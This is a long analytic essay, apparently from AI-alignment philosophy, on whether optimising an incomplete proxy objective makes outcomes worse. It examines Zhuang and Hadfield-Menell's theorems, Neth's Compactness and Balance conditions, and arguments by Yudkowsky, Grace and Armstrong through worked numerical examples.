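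The best-known reason to expect advanced AI to act like a maximiser of expected utility comes from decision theory. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent that violates transitivity might prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. It would pay a penny for each exchange and end up back where it started, but three pennies poorer. On this argument, developers want competent systems, so advanced AI will not be open to such exploitation and will therefore act like an expected utility maximiser.

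This argument has gaps. Nobody has found a similar argument showing that violating continuity leads to a certain loss. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation, which a system could often use for something more valuable than protection from a trader it may never meet. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive. The argument may still show that development pushes AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, but that is a much weaker conclusion.

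The bigger problem is that the conclusion is too weak to support line 1. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a point for each action the system actually takes and nothing for any other. So even if an AI system maximises a utility function, we don't know whether that function leaves out anything we value. Line 1 needs the narrower claim that the system pushes a particular incomplete proxy as high as it can.

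That narrower claim can be true of a system that violates the axioms. Suppose a board votes for product A over B, B over C, and C over A, but its members all vote for anything that increases revenue. Anyone could exploit its inconsistent votes about the products, but it would still cut every feature of the business that costs money and brings none in.

Another NeurIPS reviewer rejected the model because they thought it implicitly assumed an AI with general abilities, which no system had in 2020. Engineers design AI systems for specific, limited tasks, and part of their work is to create an objective and test whether the resulting performance is safe and acceptable. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already complained that studies of very advanced AI usually treat it as the mind of a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human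 decision makers.

The reviewer's point about general abilities is weaker now than when it was made. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes systems that receive a goal and decide how to pursue it, including which tools to use and what to delegate. The model also doesn't depend on general abilities. Recommending content is a narrow task, but it still affects diversity and well-being because all four features in that example share the users' attention. The reviewer raised the paper's score after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed reframing the paper around a near-term problem.

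The point about testing is stronger. Engineers who check a system and correct its objective may keep it from ever coming near the end state in Theorem 1. But they can only correct what they notice. A team that measures content diversity every week will probably see it fall, but every test the team runs could miss a slow decline in community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

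## What would have to be true for this to be bad?

It isn't always bad for a feature the proxy omits to be at its minimum, as we saw with the charity that moved all its money to its better programme. Neth gives an example with the same structure, in which the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, neither feature can fall below 0, and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. Someone who maximises the proxy *y* ends at (0, 5), where *x* is at its minimum and true utility is 10, its highest possible value. Lowering the minimum of *x* would raise true utility further. If *x* could fall to −10, *y* would rise to 15 and true utility to 20.

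*The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post, separates two complaints about proxies. The first is that maximising a proxy raises true utility by less than maximising true utility would. The post calls this a tautology. No proxy can do better, but Neth's example shows that one can do equally well. The second is proxy failure, in which true utility eventually falls, and that is not a tautology.

To show this, the post takes any true utility *V* and any proxy *U*, and defines a second utility *V*′ = 2*U* − *V*. Suppose *U* takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 while *V* takes the values 1, 2, 2.5 and 2. Then *V*′ takes the values 1, 2, 3.5 and 6. *U* is an equally accurate proxy for both utilities at first, but later *V* falls while *V*′ rises faster than *U*. So we can't expect true utility to fall just because somebody is maximising a proxy for it; we must also know something about what people value.

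Commenters objected that defining *V*′ in terms of the proxy is cheating. In the example where true utility is happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*, and the proxy is happiness, *x*, *V*′ would be *x* − *y*, which treats beauty as bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases by assuming that more of each feature is better. But *x* + 2*y* also satisfies that assumption, so line 2 of the argument needs further support.

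### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, concerns the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and reach at least a chosen level of true utility, ignoring the lower bounds. The condition holds if this set is closed and bounded for every level we could choose. The set is always closed, meaning that it includes its own edges, because cost and true utility are continuous. It is bounded if no feature can rise or fall forever within it. Compactness therefore requires that, if we move far enough in any direction, the world either breaks the cost constraint or becomes worse than the chosen level.

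The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. The budget keeps each feature below about 4.32. If we choose a level of 0, beauty cannot be below −4.32, because happiness could not make up the difference. If we choose −10, the limit is −14.32. The example with true utility *x* + 2*y* fails Compactness, because *x* can fall without limit while true utility rises. For example, the state (−100, 105) is within its budget and has a true utility of 110.

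Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 states that Compactness holds if and only if the following is true:

> Suppose a proxy is continuous and strictly increasing but omits a feature *k*. Then for every level *v* of true utility, there is a number *B* such that, if the lower bound of *k* is below *B*, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility to *v* or below.

*B* is chosen last, so it can depend on the level, the proxy and the feature. When happiness is the proxy, *B* is about −4.32 for a level of 0 and about −14.32 for a level of −10. No single bound brings true utility below every level, because true utility is finite for any particular bound. If beauty's lower bound is −*b*, happiness ends at log₂(20 − 2^(−*b*)), so true utility approaches 4.32 − *b* as *b* grows.

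Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off" (the principal is the person the robot works for). They are more careful after the proof, where they explain that their theorem shows this only for worlds whose lower bounds are low enough.

Neth's restatement of the theorem has "some unmentioned feature" where the original has "every", so the original is stronger. Under the original, if a proxy omits both content diversity and community well-being, a low enough bound on either one is sufficient for the loss.

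### Why Compactness leads to a loss

The proof that Compactness leads to a loss uses the same exchange of resources as the proof of Theorem 1.

1. Choose a level *v*, and take all the affordable states with true utility of at least *v*. This set is closed and bounded, so feature *k* has a lowest value in it. Call that value *B*, and suppose that the lower bound of *k* is below *B*.
2. Among the states in the set that respect every lower bound, find one with the highest proxy value. There must be one, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set. (If no state in the set respects the bounds, every feasible state is already worse than *v*.)
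3. In that state, *k* is at *B* or higher, so it is still above its lower bound. The robot can therefore lower *k* slightly and use the resources this frees to raise a feature that the proxy mentions.
4. The new state is feasible, and its proxy value is higher than that of any feasible state with true utility of at least *v*. The robot eventually pushes the proxy past that point, and true utility is then below *v*.

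To prove the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that Compactness fails, which means that for some level of true utility, the feasible states that reach it extend forever in some direction. They then construct a proxy and a path that keeps returning to those states while the proxy rises as far as it can, so true utility never stays below that level for good.

Even when one proxy is harmless, others may still be harmful. Suppose true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5. Maximising *y* is harmless. But if *y* can fall to −*b*, maximising *x* leads to (5 + *b*, −*b*), where true utility is 5 − *b*. This falls without limit as *b* grows, even though Compactness fails.

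### Diminishing returns

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that guarantees Compactness. It uses the *sensitivity* of a feature, which is how much true utility rises per unit of resources spent on raising that feature a little. In symbols, it is ∂*u*/∂*s*ᵢ divided by ∂*c*/∂*s*ᵢ. The condition has three parts:

- Each feature's sensitivity never increases as the feature rises, and it tends to 0.
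- True utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature.
- The cost of raising a feature a little never falls below some fixed positive rate.

The first part matters most. It means diminishing returns on resources, which can happen because each further unit of a feature is worth less or takes more resources. In the happiness and beauty example, each further unit of happiness takes more resources, which lowers the sensitivity of happiness from about 0.18 at *x* = 3 to 0.09 at *x* = 4. The example fails the third part, because raising happiness from −11 to −10 takes hardly any resources, but it still satisfies Compactness. The condition is therefore sufficient for Compactness but not necessary.

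With true utility *x* + 2*y* and a budget of *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the sensitivities are always 1 and 2, so moving resources from *x* to *y* always raises true utility. If we change true utility to √*x* + 2√*y*, so that each further unit is worth less, the best state becomes (1, 4), with a true utility of 5. Maximising *y* still ends at (0, 5), where true utility is only 4.47.

*When Goodharting is optimal*, another forum post, makes a similar point about a robot that does not know which of two goals is correct. One goal rewards each turn the robot spends at the left end of a row of squares, and the other rewards each turn at the right end. If every turn is worth the same, the robot should go to the end rewarded by the more probable goal and stay there forever, even if the difference in probability is tiny. If returns diminish mildly, it should keep moving between the two ends. The post suggests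 that people fear one-sided outcomes because they know their own values are not linear. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun seems worse to them than one with both.

Returns can also increase. A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* suggested a true utility of *x*² + *y* with *x* as the proxy. If the budget is again *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the world starts at (0, 5), true utility first falls from 5 to 4.75 at (0.5, 4.5) as *x* rises, then climbs to 25 at (5, 0). Someone who stopped when true utility first fell would miss the later gain. The commenter compared this to a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy. Skill at the expert's strategy is a poor guide to how well a novice plays, but it becomes a better one as the player improves.

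### Neth's objections to Compactness

Neth thinks Compactness is too weak, because it shows only what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough. The slight gain from (2, 2), for example, depends on beauty's lower bound of 0, and he writes that "the lower bound rescues us".

The outcome can be very sensitive to that bound. This table shows what happens when the proxy is happiness and only beauty's lower bound varies.

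| Lower bound of beauty | Final true utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −0.3 | 3.96 | −2.04 | −0.04 |
| −10 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

Compactness holds in every row. It does not depend on the lower bounds or the starting state, so we cannot use it to tell the rows where maximising happiness helps from those where it does harm.

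Even when compactness holds, as in this example from one of Neth's footnotes, maximising the proxy can lead to the best feasible state. Here *x* takes eight times as many resources as before, so the budget is 2^(*x*+3) + 2^*y* ≤ 20. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, both lower bounds are 0, and the proxy is *y*. Maximising *y* ends at (0, 3.58), where true utility is 7.17, and no feasible state is better. Raising *x* to 1 would leave only 4 units of resources for *y* and reduce true utility to 5.

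Neth also thinks Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning it can never fall past some fixed value. If we choose a level below that value, every feasible state reaches it. Lowering a feature only frees resources, so the feasible states extend downwards forever. The set of states that reach the level is therefore unbounded, and so not compact.

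His example is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x*+*y*))), an S-shaped curve that lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states in the same order as *x* + *y*, so maximising happiness from (3, 3) still makes the world worse, although Compactness now fails. Neth adds that we have independent reasons to prefer bounded utility functions, because unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

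This second objection is correct about the condition as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state it, but a small change would answer it. Their proof deals with one level of true utility at a time. With the sigmoid function, the set of feasible states is closed and bounded for every level above 0. The condition fails only for levels of 0 and below, which true utility cannot reach. If Compactness covered only levels above the lowest value that true utility can approach, the proof would still work for those levels. A low enough bound on beauty would then bring true utility as close to 0 as we like. The change would not answer the objection that Compactness is too weak.

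Cross and colleagues instead define catastrophe relative to the range of outcomes, so their definition works whether utility is bounded or unbounded. They call a value function *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every initial distribution over states, expected true value ends at or below *η* as the strength of optimisation grows without limit. The threshold *η* can be anything from the lowest possible true value up to, but not including, the highest. In the happiness and beauty example, feasible states have true utilities from 0 to 6.64, and happiness is a 4.25-catastrophic proxy. The word "catastrophic" is misleading when *η* is high, because a proxy that always ended at a true utility of 6.6, close to the maximum, would be 6.6-catastrophic.

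### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions about the states that are feasible given the actual lower bounds. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best feasible state, some unmentioned feature is above its minimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is minimised is worse than the status quo.

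Combining each condition with Theorem 1 gives a result. Under Theorem 1, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum in any state where the path settles.

- **From Minimal Balance.** Every best feasible state has some unmentioned feature above its minimum. The end state has none, so it is not a best feasible state.
- **From Actual Balance.** Let *k* be the feature that the condition picks out. Since *k* is minimised in the end state, the end state is worse than the status quo. True utility is continuous, so it must eventually fall below its starting level and stay there.

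Actual Balance also entails Minimal Balance. Under Actual Balance, every feasible state in which *k* is minimised is worse than the status quo. The status quo is feasible, so every best feasible state is at least as good as the status quo. Therefore *k* is above its minimum in every best feasible state, as Minimal Balance requires.

The converse does not hold, as we can see by varying the status quo in the happiness and beauty example. The proxy is happiness, so the only unmentioned feature is beauty. The best state without beauty is (4.25, 0), so Actual Balance holds whenever the status quo has a true utility above 4.25.

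| Status quo (*x*, *y*) | True utility | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | holds | holds | −1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | holds | fails | +0.25 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | holds | holds | −0.75 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | holds | holds | −1.75 |

Minimal Balance holds in every row because the best feasible state, (3.32, 3.32), does not depend on where the world starts. Minimal Balance correctly implies that maximising happiness from (2, 2) falls short of the best, but it gives no reason to avoid maximising happiness if the only alternative is to do nothing.

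The name "Actual Balance" is a little misleading, because the condition depends on how good the status quo is compared with the best state that lacks the feature. At (2, 2), happiness and beauty are even, but the condition fails because so much of the budget is unused that the best world without beauty would be an improvement. The condition holds at (4, 1), even though happiness and beauty are very uneven there.

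This also makes half of Neth's definition unnecessary. If the status quo is better than every feasible state in which *k* is minimised, *k* cannot be minimised in the status quo, since otherwise the status quo would be better than itself.

Both conditions allow some exchanges. From (2, 4), for example, giving up some beauty for happiness raises true utility from 6 to a peak of 6.64, after which giving up more lowers it. In the academic department, Actual Balance allows research success to increase when the staff publish more papers of slightly lower significance. It requires only that a department whose papers have the least possible significance be worse than the present one, however many papers it publishes.

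### A condition stronger than it needs to be

When a proxy omits several features, Actual Balance is a stronger condition than the result needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation website is an example, with lower bounds of 0 and a proxy of revenue plus engagement quality. If revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, maximising the proxy lowers true utility from 16 to about 14.1.

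Actual Balance fails in this case. If we minimise diversity alone, true utility can still reach 17.3, the level it ends at when the proxy includes the other three features. That is better than the status quo, and the same is true of well-being, so neither unmentioned feature satisfies the condition. But maximising the two-feature proxy makes things worse, because it minimises both unmentioned features.

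It would be enough to require only that every feasible state in which *all* the unmentioned features are minimised is worse than the status quo. For the website, the best such state has a true utility of 14.1, below the status quo's 16, so this weaker condition correctly predicts the loss. Neth defines Actual Balance as the stronger condition, but he explains it informally as the weaker one, saying that minimising all the features the proxy leaves out will make things worse.

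### How much do the conditions assume about utility?

People who doubt that anyone can put numbers on value may wonder which of these conditions they can accept. Neth answers by asking how far we can change the utility function without affecting whether a condition holds.

If Compactness holds for *u*, it also holds for *au* + *b* whenever *a* is above 0. Changing *u* to *au* + *b* is like converting degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero and the size of the unit may change, but a loss that was twice as big as another still is. Compactness can fail under other changes that preserve the ranking of states. For example, it holds for *x* + *y* but not for the sigmoid of *x* + *y*, which ranks states the same way.

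Changing the values we assign to states without changing their ranking doesn't affect whether Actual Balance holds, because the condition is defined only by which states are worse than others. Neth adds that the ranking need not be complete. Someone might be unable to say whether a world with more happiness and less beauty is better than ours, but still be sure that ours is better than any world without beauty. Minimal Balance requires even less information about the ranking, since it depends only on which feasible states are best. Giving those states a value of 1 and all others 0 would not change whether it holds.

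Neth counts these weaker requirements in favour of his conditions. The weaker requirements remove one reason to reject the conditions, but they don't make it any more likely that today's world is better than every world without beauty. They also limit what we can conclude, because Actual Balance implies that the end state is worse than the status quo, but not how much worse.

Restricting Compactness to levels above the lowest value that true utility can approach also narrows the gap between Compactness and Actual Balance. The restricted version still holds after any continuous change to true utility that preserves the ranking, because such a change only relabels the levels.

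### Does Actual Balance support the premise or restate it?

According to line 2 of the argument, minimising all unmentioned features is bad. According to Actual Balance, minimising one of them is worse than the status quo. These are the same claim if the proxy omits only one feature and "bad" means worse than the status quo. Anyone who doubts line 2 has the same reason to doubt Actual Balance.

In the happiness and beauty example, Actual Balance is equivalent to the conclusion. The best feasible state without beauty is (4.25, 0), which is also where maximising happiness ends. So to check that Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), we compare the status quo with the end state, and we could draw the conclusion from that comparison alone.

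A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* said the post begged the question by arguing against Goodhart's law from an assumed utility function that contradicts it. The same objection applies to anyone who defends line 2 by assuming a utility function that makes it true.

Neth's best defence is that we can use Actual Balance to judge proxies that nobody has examined. Suppose the recommendation website starts with all four features at 4.5, so that true utility is 18. The best state in which any one feature is minimised has a true utility of 17.3. This comparison shows that every proxy that omits at least one of the four features ends below the status quo, whatever weights it gives to the others, so we don't have to work out where each proxy would end. For this website, then, the condition does more than restate the conclusion about a particular proxy.

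The comparison is also often easier to make than a prediction. Staff can judge that their department would be worse than it is now if its papers had no significance, without knowing how far the paper count would rise or how a dean would weigh papers against grants.

That defence shows that the condition is useful, but we still need a reason to believe it. Neth offers a heuristic argument for Minimal Balance that treats features as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Maximising true utility gives the best settlement for all the parties, while maximising the proxy gives the best settlement for only some of them. It would be odd if the best settlement for all gave nothing to any of the parties the proxy leaves out. Neth says this fits axiomatic models of bargaining such as John Nash's, from 1950, which picks the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. Since the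 product is 0 when any party gains nothing, Nash's solution gives every party something whenever that is possible.

But features, unlike people, have no claim to a share. With the budget *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and gains measured from 0, Nash's solution is (2.5, 2.5). If true utility is *x* + 2*y*, this split is worth 7.5, while spending the whole budget on *y* is worth 10. The analogy therefore supports Minimal Balance only if true utility behaves more like a product than like a sum, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

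Neth supports Actual Balance with Chesterton's Fence, G. K. Chesterton's story of a reformer who wants to clear away a fence because he sees no use for it, and is told to find out first why somebody put it there. There may also be some reason for the way things are, so people who cannot measure everything that matters should hesitate before changing it radically. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that every state without the feature is worse than the status quo. Someone at (2, 2) could make the same argument for keeping beauty, even though a state without it would be better by 0.25.

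The structure of true utility can give a better reason. *An information theory for preferences* defines a class of "attribute dominance" utility functions, for which an outcome is among the worst possible if any one feature is at its minimum. One example is *x* × *y*, where both features have a minimum of 0. If true utility has this structure and the status quo is not already among the worst states, Actual Balance follows for every feature and every proxy that omits one. With *x* × *y*, it holds even when the status quo is (2, 2), where true utility is 4, because every state without beauty is worth 0.

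This derivation isn't circular, because it assumes nothing about where maximising a proxy leads. It replaces a claim about one status quo with a claim about how features combine, which people can test against their judgements in many other cases. But the new claim is strong, because it implies that no amount of happiness is worth anything in a world without beauty. Somebody who thinks the values of the two simply add up will reject it.

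## Can gains elsewhere make up for a feature that is lost?

If the values of happiness and beauty add, a large enough rise in happiness can make up for losing all the beauty, but if they multiply, no rise is large enough. A lost feature needs making up for only if it had value, though, and many of the features that a proxy omits have none, while some have negative value.

### Features that nobody would miss

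Whether Theorem 1 applies to a feature depends on the resources the feature uses, not on its value. A department that maximises its paper count will spend less time on making its papers significant, but also less time on forms that nobody reads.

Suppose the 20 units of resources in the happiness and beauty example must also cover paperwork, and each unit of paperwork uses one unit of resources. The world starts with happiness at 3, beauty at 2 and paperwork at 8, which uses all 20 units. Maximising happiness raises it to 4.25 and reduces beauty and paperwork to 0. If paperwork is neutral, true utility falls from 5 to 4.25, and the whole loss comes from beauty. Shifting only the paperwork's resources to happiness would have raised happiness to 4 and kept beauty at 2, for a total of 6.

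If each unit of paperwork takes 0.1 off true utility, true utility starts at 4.2 and maximising happiness raises it very slightly. Removing the paperwork does some good, and removing the beauty does some harm. Line 2 of the argument is about their combined effect, so we can't judge it by the loss of beauty alone.

People don't usually spend resources on things they think worthless, so if a feature that a proxy omits takes up resources now, it is probably worth something to somebody. This gives some force to Chesterton's Fence, which Neth uses to support Actual Balance. But the person who benefits may be an official whose job is to process unnecessary forms, so the spending is stronger evidence that someone benefits than that the world is better for it.

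A feature can also matter only as a means to something else. A city that maximises the number of journeys its people can make will stop keeping horses once it has buses. This is a loss for people who liked having horses around, but not for those who valued them only for pulling carts. Neth notes that some features in the model may not themselves be a kind of value, and for those we have to ask what else could serve the same purpose.

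### Features that matter a little

So far a unit of beauty has been worth as much as a unit of happiness. If it is worth less, the same end state can be a loss, an improvement or the best attainable outcome. The table keeps the limit of 20 units and the starting point of (3, 3), and varies only how much a unit of beauty is worth.

| Worth of a unit of beauty, in units of happiness | True utility at (3, 3) | After maximising happiness | Best attainable |
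|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 5.11 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.25 | 4.41 |
| 0.05 | 3.15 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

If a unit of beauty is worth more than about 0.42 units of happiness, maximising happiness makes the world worse than it was. Below that, the gain in happiness outweighs the loss of beauty. Below 1/19, or about 0.05, the best state has no beauty, so Minimal Balance fails as well as Actual Balance. In the last row, beauty still has a little value, but not enough to justify the resources it would take.

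Gains elsewhere may not make up for the loss of minor things, because most proxies leave out many of them at once and the losses add up.

Suppose there are twenty minor features besides happiness, and one unit of each is worth 0.1 units of happiness. Every feature starts at 3 and so takes 8 units of resources, and the budget is 168 units, just enough for all twenty-one. True utility starts at 9, with 3 from happiness and 6 from the rest. Giving up one minor feature frees 7 units of resources, which adds 0.91 to happiness, while the lost feature subtracts only 0.3 from true utility. Giving up three more also helps, and true utility reaches 9.97. From the fifth onwards, each exchange loses more than it gains, because each further unit of happiness takes more resources than the last. After all twenty are given up, happiness is at 7.21 and nothing else is left, so true utility has fallen from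 9 to 7.21.

Nobody could have predicted this by asking, for each feature, whether the world could do without it, because the answer would have been yes every time.

### A larger budget

Neth's limit of 20 units is tight, because it keeps happiness below 4.32 however little beauty there is. If we raise the limit to 2,000 units and change nothing else, maximising happiness from (3, 3) ends at about (10.97, 0). True utility rises from 6 to 10.97, even though no beauty is left. Actual Balance fails, since it requires every feasible world without beauty to be worse than the status quo. Minimal Balance still holds, because the best feasible state is now (9.97, 9.97), with a true utility of 19.93.

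Giving up beauty was not worth it. At (3, 3) the world uses only 16 of its 2,000 units. If the optimiser first puts the 1,984 idle units into happiness and leaves beauty at 3, happiness rises to 10.96 and true utility to 13.96. If it then gives up all the beauty, it frees 7 more units, which raise happiness by only about 0.005. Using the idle units therefore adds almost 8 to true utility, and giving up beauty then lowers it by almost 3.

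If the world started with no idle resources, maximising happiness would make it worse at this limit too. Any division of the full 2,000 units that leaves both features above 0 has a true utility of more than 10.97.

So the raised limit is a counterexample to Actual Balance, but it is a poor argument for maximising happiness if the growth was possible without losing the beauty. A defender of the proxy can reply that it wasn't possible, because nobody can measure beauty and so nobody can be sure of holding it at 3. That may be right in some cases, but people often protect things they can't measure well, for example by putting a wood or an old street off limits and letting everything else change.

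### Substitutes and complements

The counterexample also depends on adding happiness and beauty together. Economists call two goods *substitutes* when more of one can make up for less of the other, as with tea and coffee. They call them *complements* when having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with left and right shoes. Happiness and beauty are perfect substitutes if total value is their sum, but complements if it is their product, *x* × *y*. With a product, no amount of happiness is worth anything when beauty is zero.

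Some functions fall in between. For example, (√*x* + √*y*)² equals *x* + *y* + 2√(*xy*). When either feature is 0, the 2√(*xy*) term disappears, but the other feature still adds its own value.

| True utility | At (3, 3) | After maximising happiness, limit 20 | After maximising happiness, limit 2,000 | Limit above which maximising happiness beats the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 6 | 4.25 | 10.97 | 65 |
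| (√*x* + √*y*)² | 12 | 4.25 | 10.97 | 4,097 |
| *x* × *y* | 9 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row. In the middle row, 2,000 units are not enough to make up for the lost beauty, but 5,000 would be. Mild complementarity therefore means that larger gains are needed elsewhere to make up for a lost feature, but it can still be done.

The veto in the last row depends on where the minimum lies. If beauty could not fall below 0.5, maximising happiness with 2,000 units would give a true utility of about 5.5, still less than 9. With a limit above about 262,000 units, however, the gain in happiness would make up for the lost beauty, because happiness still adds to true utility when beauty is 0.5. So "no gain can compensate" holds only if the features are complements and the omitted one contributes nothing at its lowest possible level.

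### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) makes the best-known case for treating some values as indispensable. He imagines minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part of it, and asks what future they would make.

One of these minds lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither. A third has every value except that it puts no value on subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, and nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.)

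He concludes that for more than one dimension of value, losing that dimension alone would leave the future worthless. He doesn't say this of every dimension: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most likely candidates, but claims only that losing one of them would remove *most* of the future's expected value.

These examples have the structure of Theorem 1. Variety uses resources, because time spent on a new experience can't be spent on the best one found so far. An optimiser has some use for variety while it is still searching, much as the factory manager had some use for healthy workers. Yudkowsky expects most maximisers to explore only as much as is efficient and then to repeat what they found.

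Whether the result is worthless depends on how bad repetition is. Suppose a mind has time for 1,000 experiences. It can repeat the best one, worth 10 the first time, or have 1,000 different ones worth 5 on average. If its objective leaves out boredom, it values the repetitions at 10,000 and the variety at 5,000, so it repeats. If each repetition is really worth half as much as the one before, the total is only 20, and almost all the value is lost. But if each is worth 99.9% of the one before, the total is about 6,320, which is still more than the variety offers. Someone who thinks a good experience is just as good the thousandth time will not think that leaving out boredom makes this future worse.

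The example of consciousness is stronger, because so many other values depend on it. If nobody experiences anything, there is no happiness, friendship or enjoyment of beauty. A person could still hold that a discovery has some value even if no one is conscious of it, but that value is very small compared with what is lost.

The case for line 2 needs only one such feature. Suppose 3 of 100 features are indispensable. A proxy that omits one feature at random has a 3% chance of omitting an indispensable one, but a proxy that omits 50 at random has an 88% chance of omitting at least one. People don't choose what to omit at random, though. They are unlikely to forget a feature they know is indispensable, and more likely to leave out one they can't measure, which may or may not be indispensable.

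### Grace's objection

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects to calling value "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples all set one component of value to zero. She argues that they show value is lost in that case, but imply little about what happens when an AI system gets every component slightly wrong.

Grace compares this with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, so faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. But while a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, machine-learning systems trained on many examples of faces almost never do. Leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, which a person might make when writing down human values from memory. Grace guesses that writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

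The running example supports her distinction. An optimiser that gives beauty a weight of 0.9 instead of its true weight of 1 reaches a true utility of 6.640, just below the possible 6.644. One that leaves beauty out reaches only 4.25. Small errors in the weights can do more harm in other cases.

This does not affect line 2, because the three-line argument is about objectives that leave something out. Grace does give a reason to think that fewer objectives will have that flaw, at least where a system learns its objective from rich examples. Her comparison is less helpful where people choose a measure by hand. A dean who counts papers, for example, is either writing down a value from memory or settling for the part of it that can be recorded in a spreadsheet.

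Grace also points out that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell within that region need be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by some other human being. People can also disagree about how much an omitted feature matters. In the table of weights, somebody who values a unit of beauty at 0.3 units of happiness thinks that the world improves when happiness replaces beauty, while somebody who values it at 0.6 thinks that it gets worse. Both might be reasonable, in which case whether line 2 is true depends on whose values are used.

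One reply is that people who seem alike can want very different things once somebody pursues their values to the limit. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of two kinds of utilitarian, who share a style of thinking and often friends. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, which at the extreme means a universe full of bliss. Negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, so an empty universe would satisfy them because it contains no suffering.

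To a classical utilitarian, the negative utilitarian has left out happiness altogether. The example is therefore another case of an omitted feature, and it doesn't show that small errors are dangerous. It is still a good example, because it shows that two people can be alike in almost every way while one gives no weight to something the other thinks essential.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply more generally that existing work already deals with Grace's points, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. They think current alignment methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. They disagree with Grace about how likely a bad objective is, but she and her critics may largely agree about what happens when an objective leaves out something vital.

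### When one extreme is the right choice

Grace doubts that the omission will happen. Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* asks whether it is always a mistake. In his example, a robot that doesn't know which of two goals is correct should stay at one end of its row if every turn there is worth the same. Even before anyone knows which goal is correct, staying there is better by both goals than dividing the time fairly.

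To illustrate his point, suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that only happiness matters and 40% likely that only beauty does. With a budget of 5 units to divide between the two, spending everything on happiness has an expected value of 3, while an even split has an expected value of 2.5. Ignoring beauty is therefore the right choice, even though there is a 40% chance that the result will be worthless.

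With the budget 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, returns diminish, and the same person should now keep plenty of beauty. Spending everything on happiness has an expected value of about 2.55, compared with 3.35 for (3.58, 3). But someone more than 95% sure that only happiness matters should still spend everything on it.

*When Goodharting is optimal* lists four reasons why maximising one thing so often looks like a disaster, and diminishing returns is only one of them. The others are that people maximise the likeliest goal and ignore the rest, that they gave the correct goal a low probability to begin with, and that the correct goal may be harder to pursue than its rivals. The post argues that people who fear the result usually know something about their values that they have not put into the objective.

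Armstrong makes a related point in *All I know is Goodhart*. His example is a utility built like *V*′ in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, equal to twice the number of pieces of metal produced minus the number of true nails. It sounds absurd because we know that people who count pieces of metal want nails, and from this we can already tell which way the proxy is likely to fail.

If that is right, the fear of losing beauty is some evidence that beauty matters. But people can't fear losing features they haven't thought of, so Armstrong's argument provides little evidence about those. A person has no particular reason to expect them to be either vital or worthless.

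### People as features

Neth describes Minimal Balance as an ideal of a "well-rounded world". Part of his reason is that if people can't measure everything that matters, it would be surprising for the things they can measure to be the only ones worth making sacrifices for.

His comparison of features to bargaining parties was weak because happiness and beauty have no claim to a share. But a feature can also be one person's well-being, and people do have claims. Let *x* be Ann's well-being and *y* be Ben's, and suppose that a government with 2,000 units to spend maximises *x* because Ben doesn't appear in its statistics. Ann's well-being rises from 3 to 10.97, and Ben's falls from 3 to 0.

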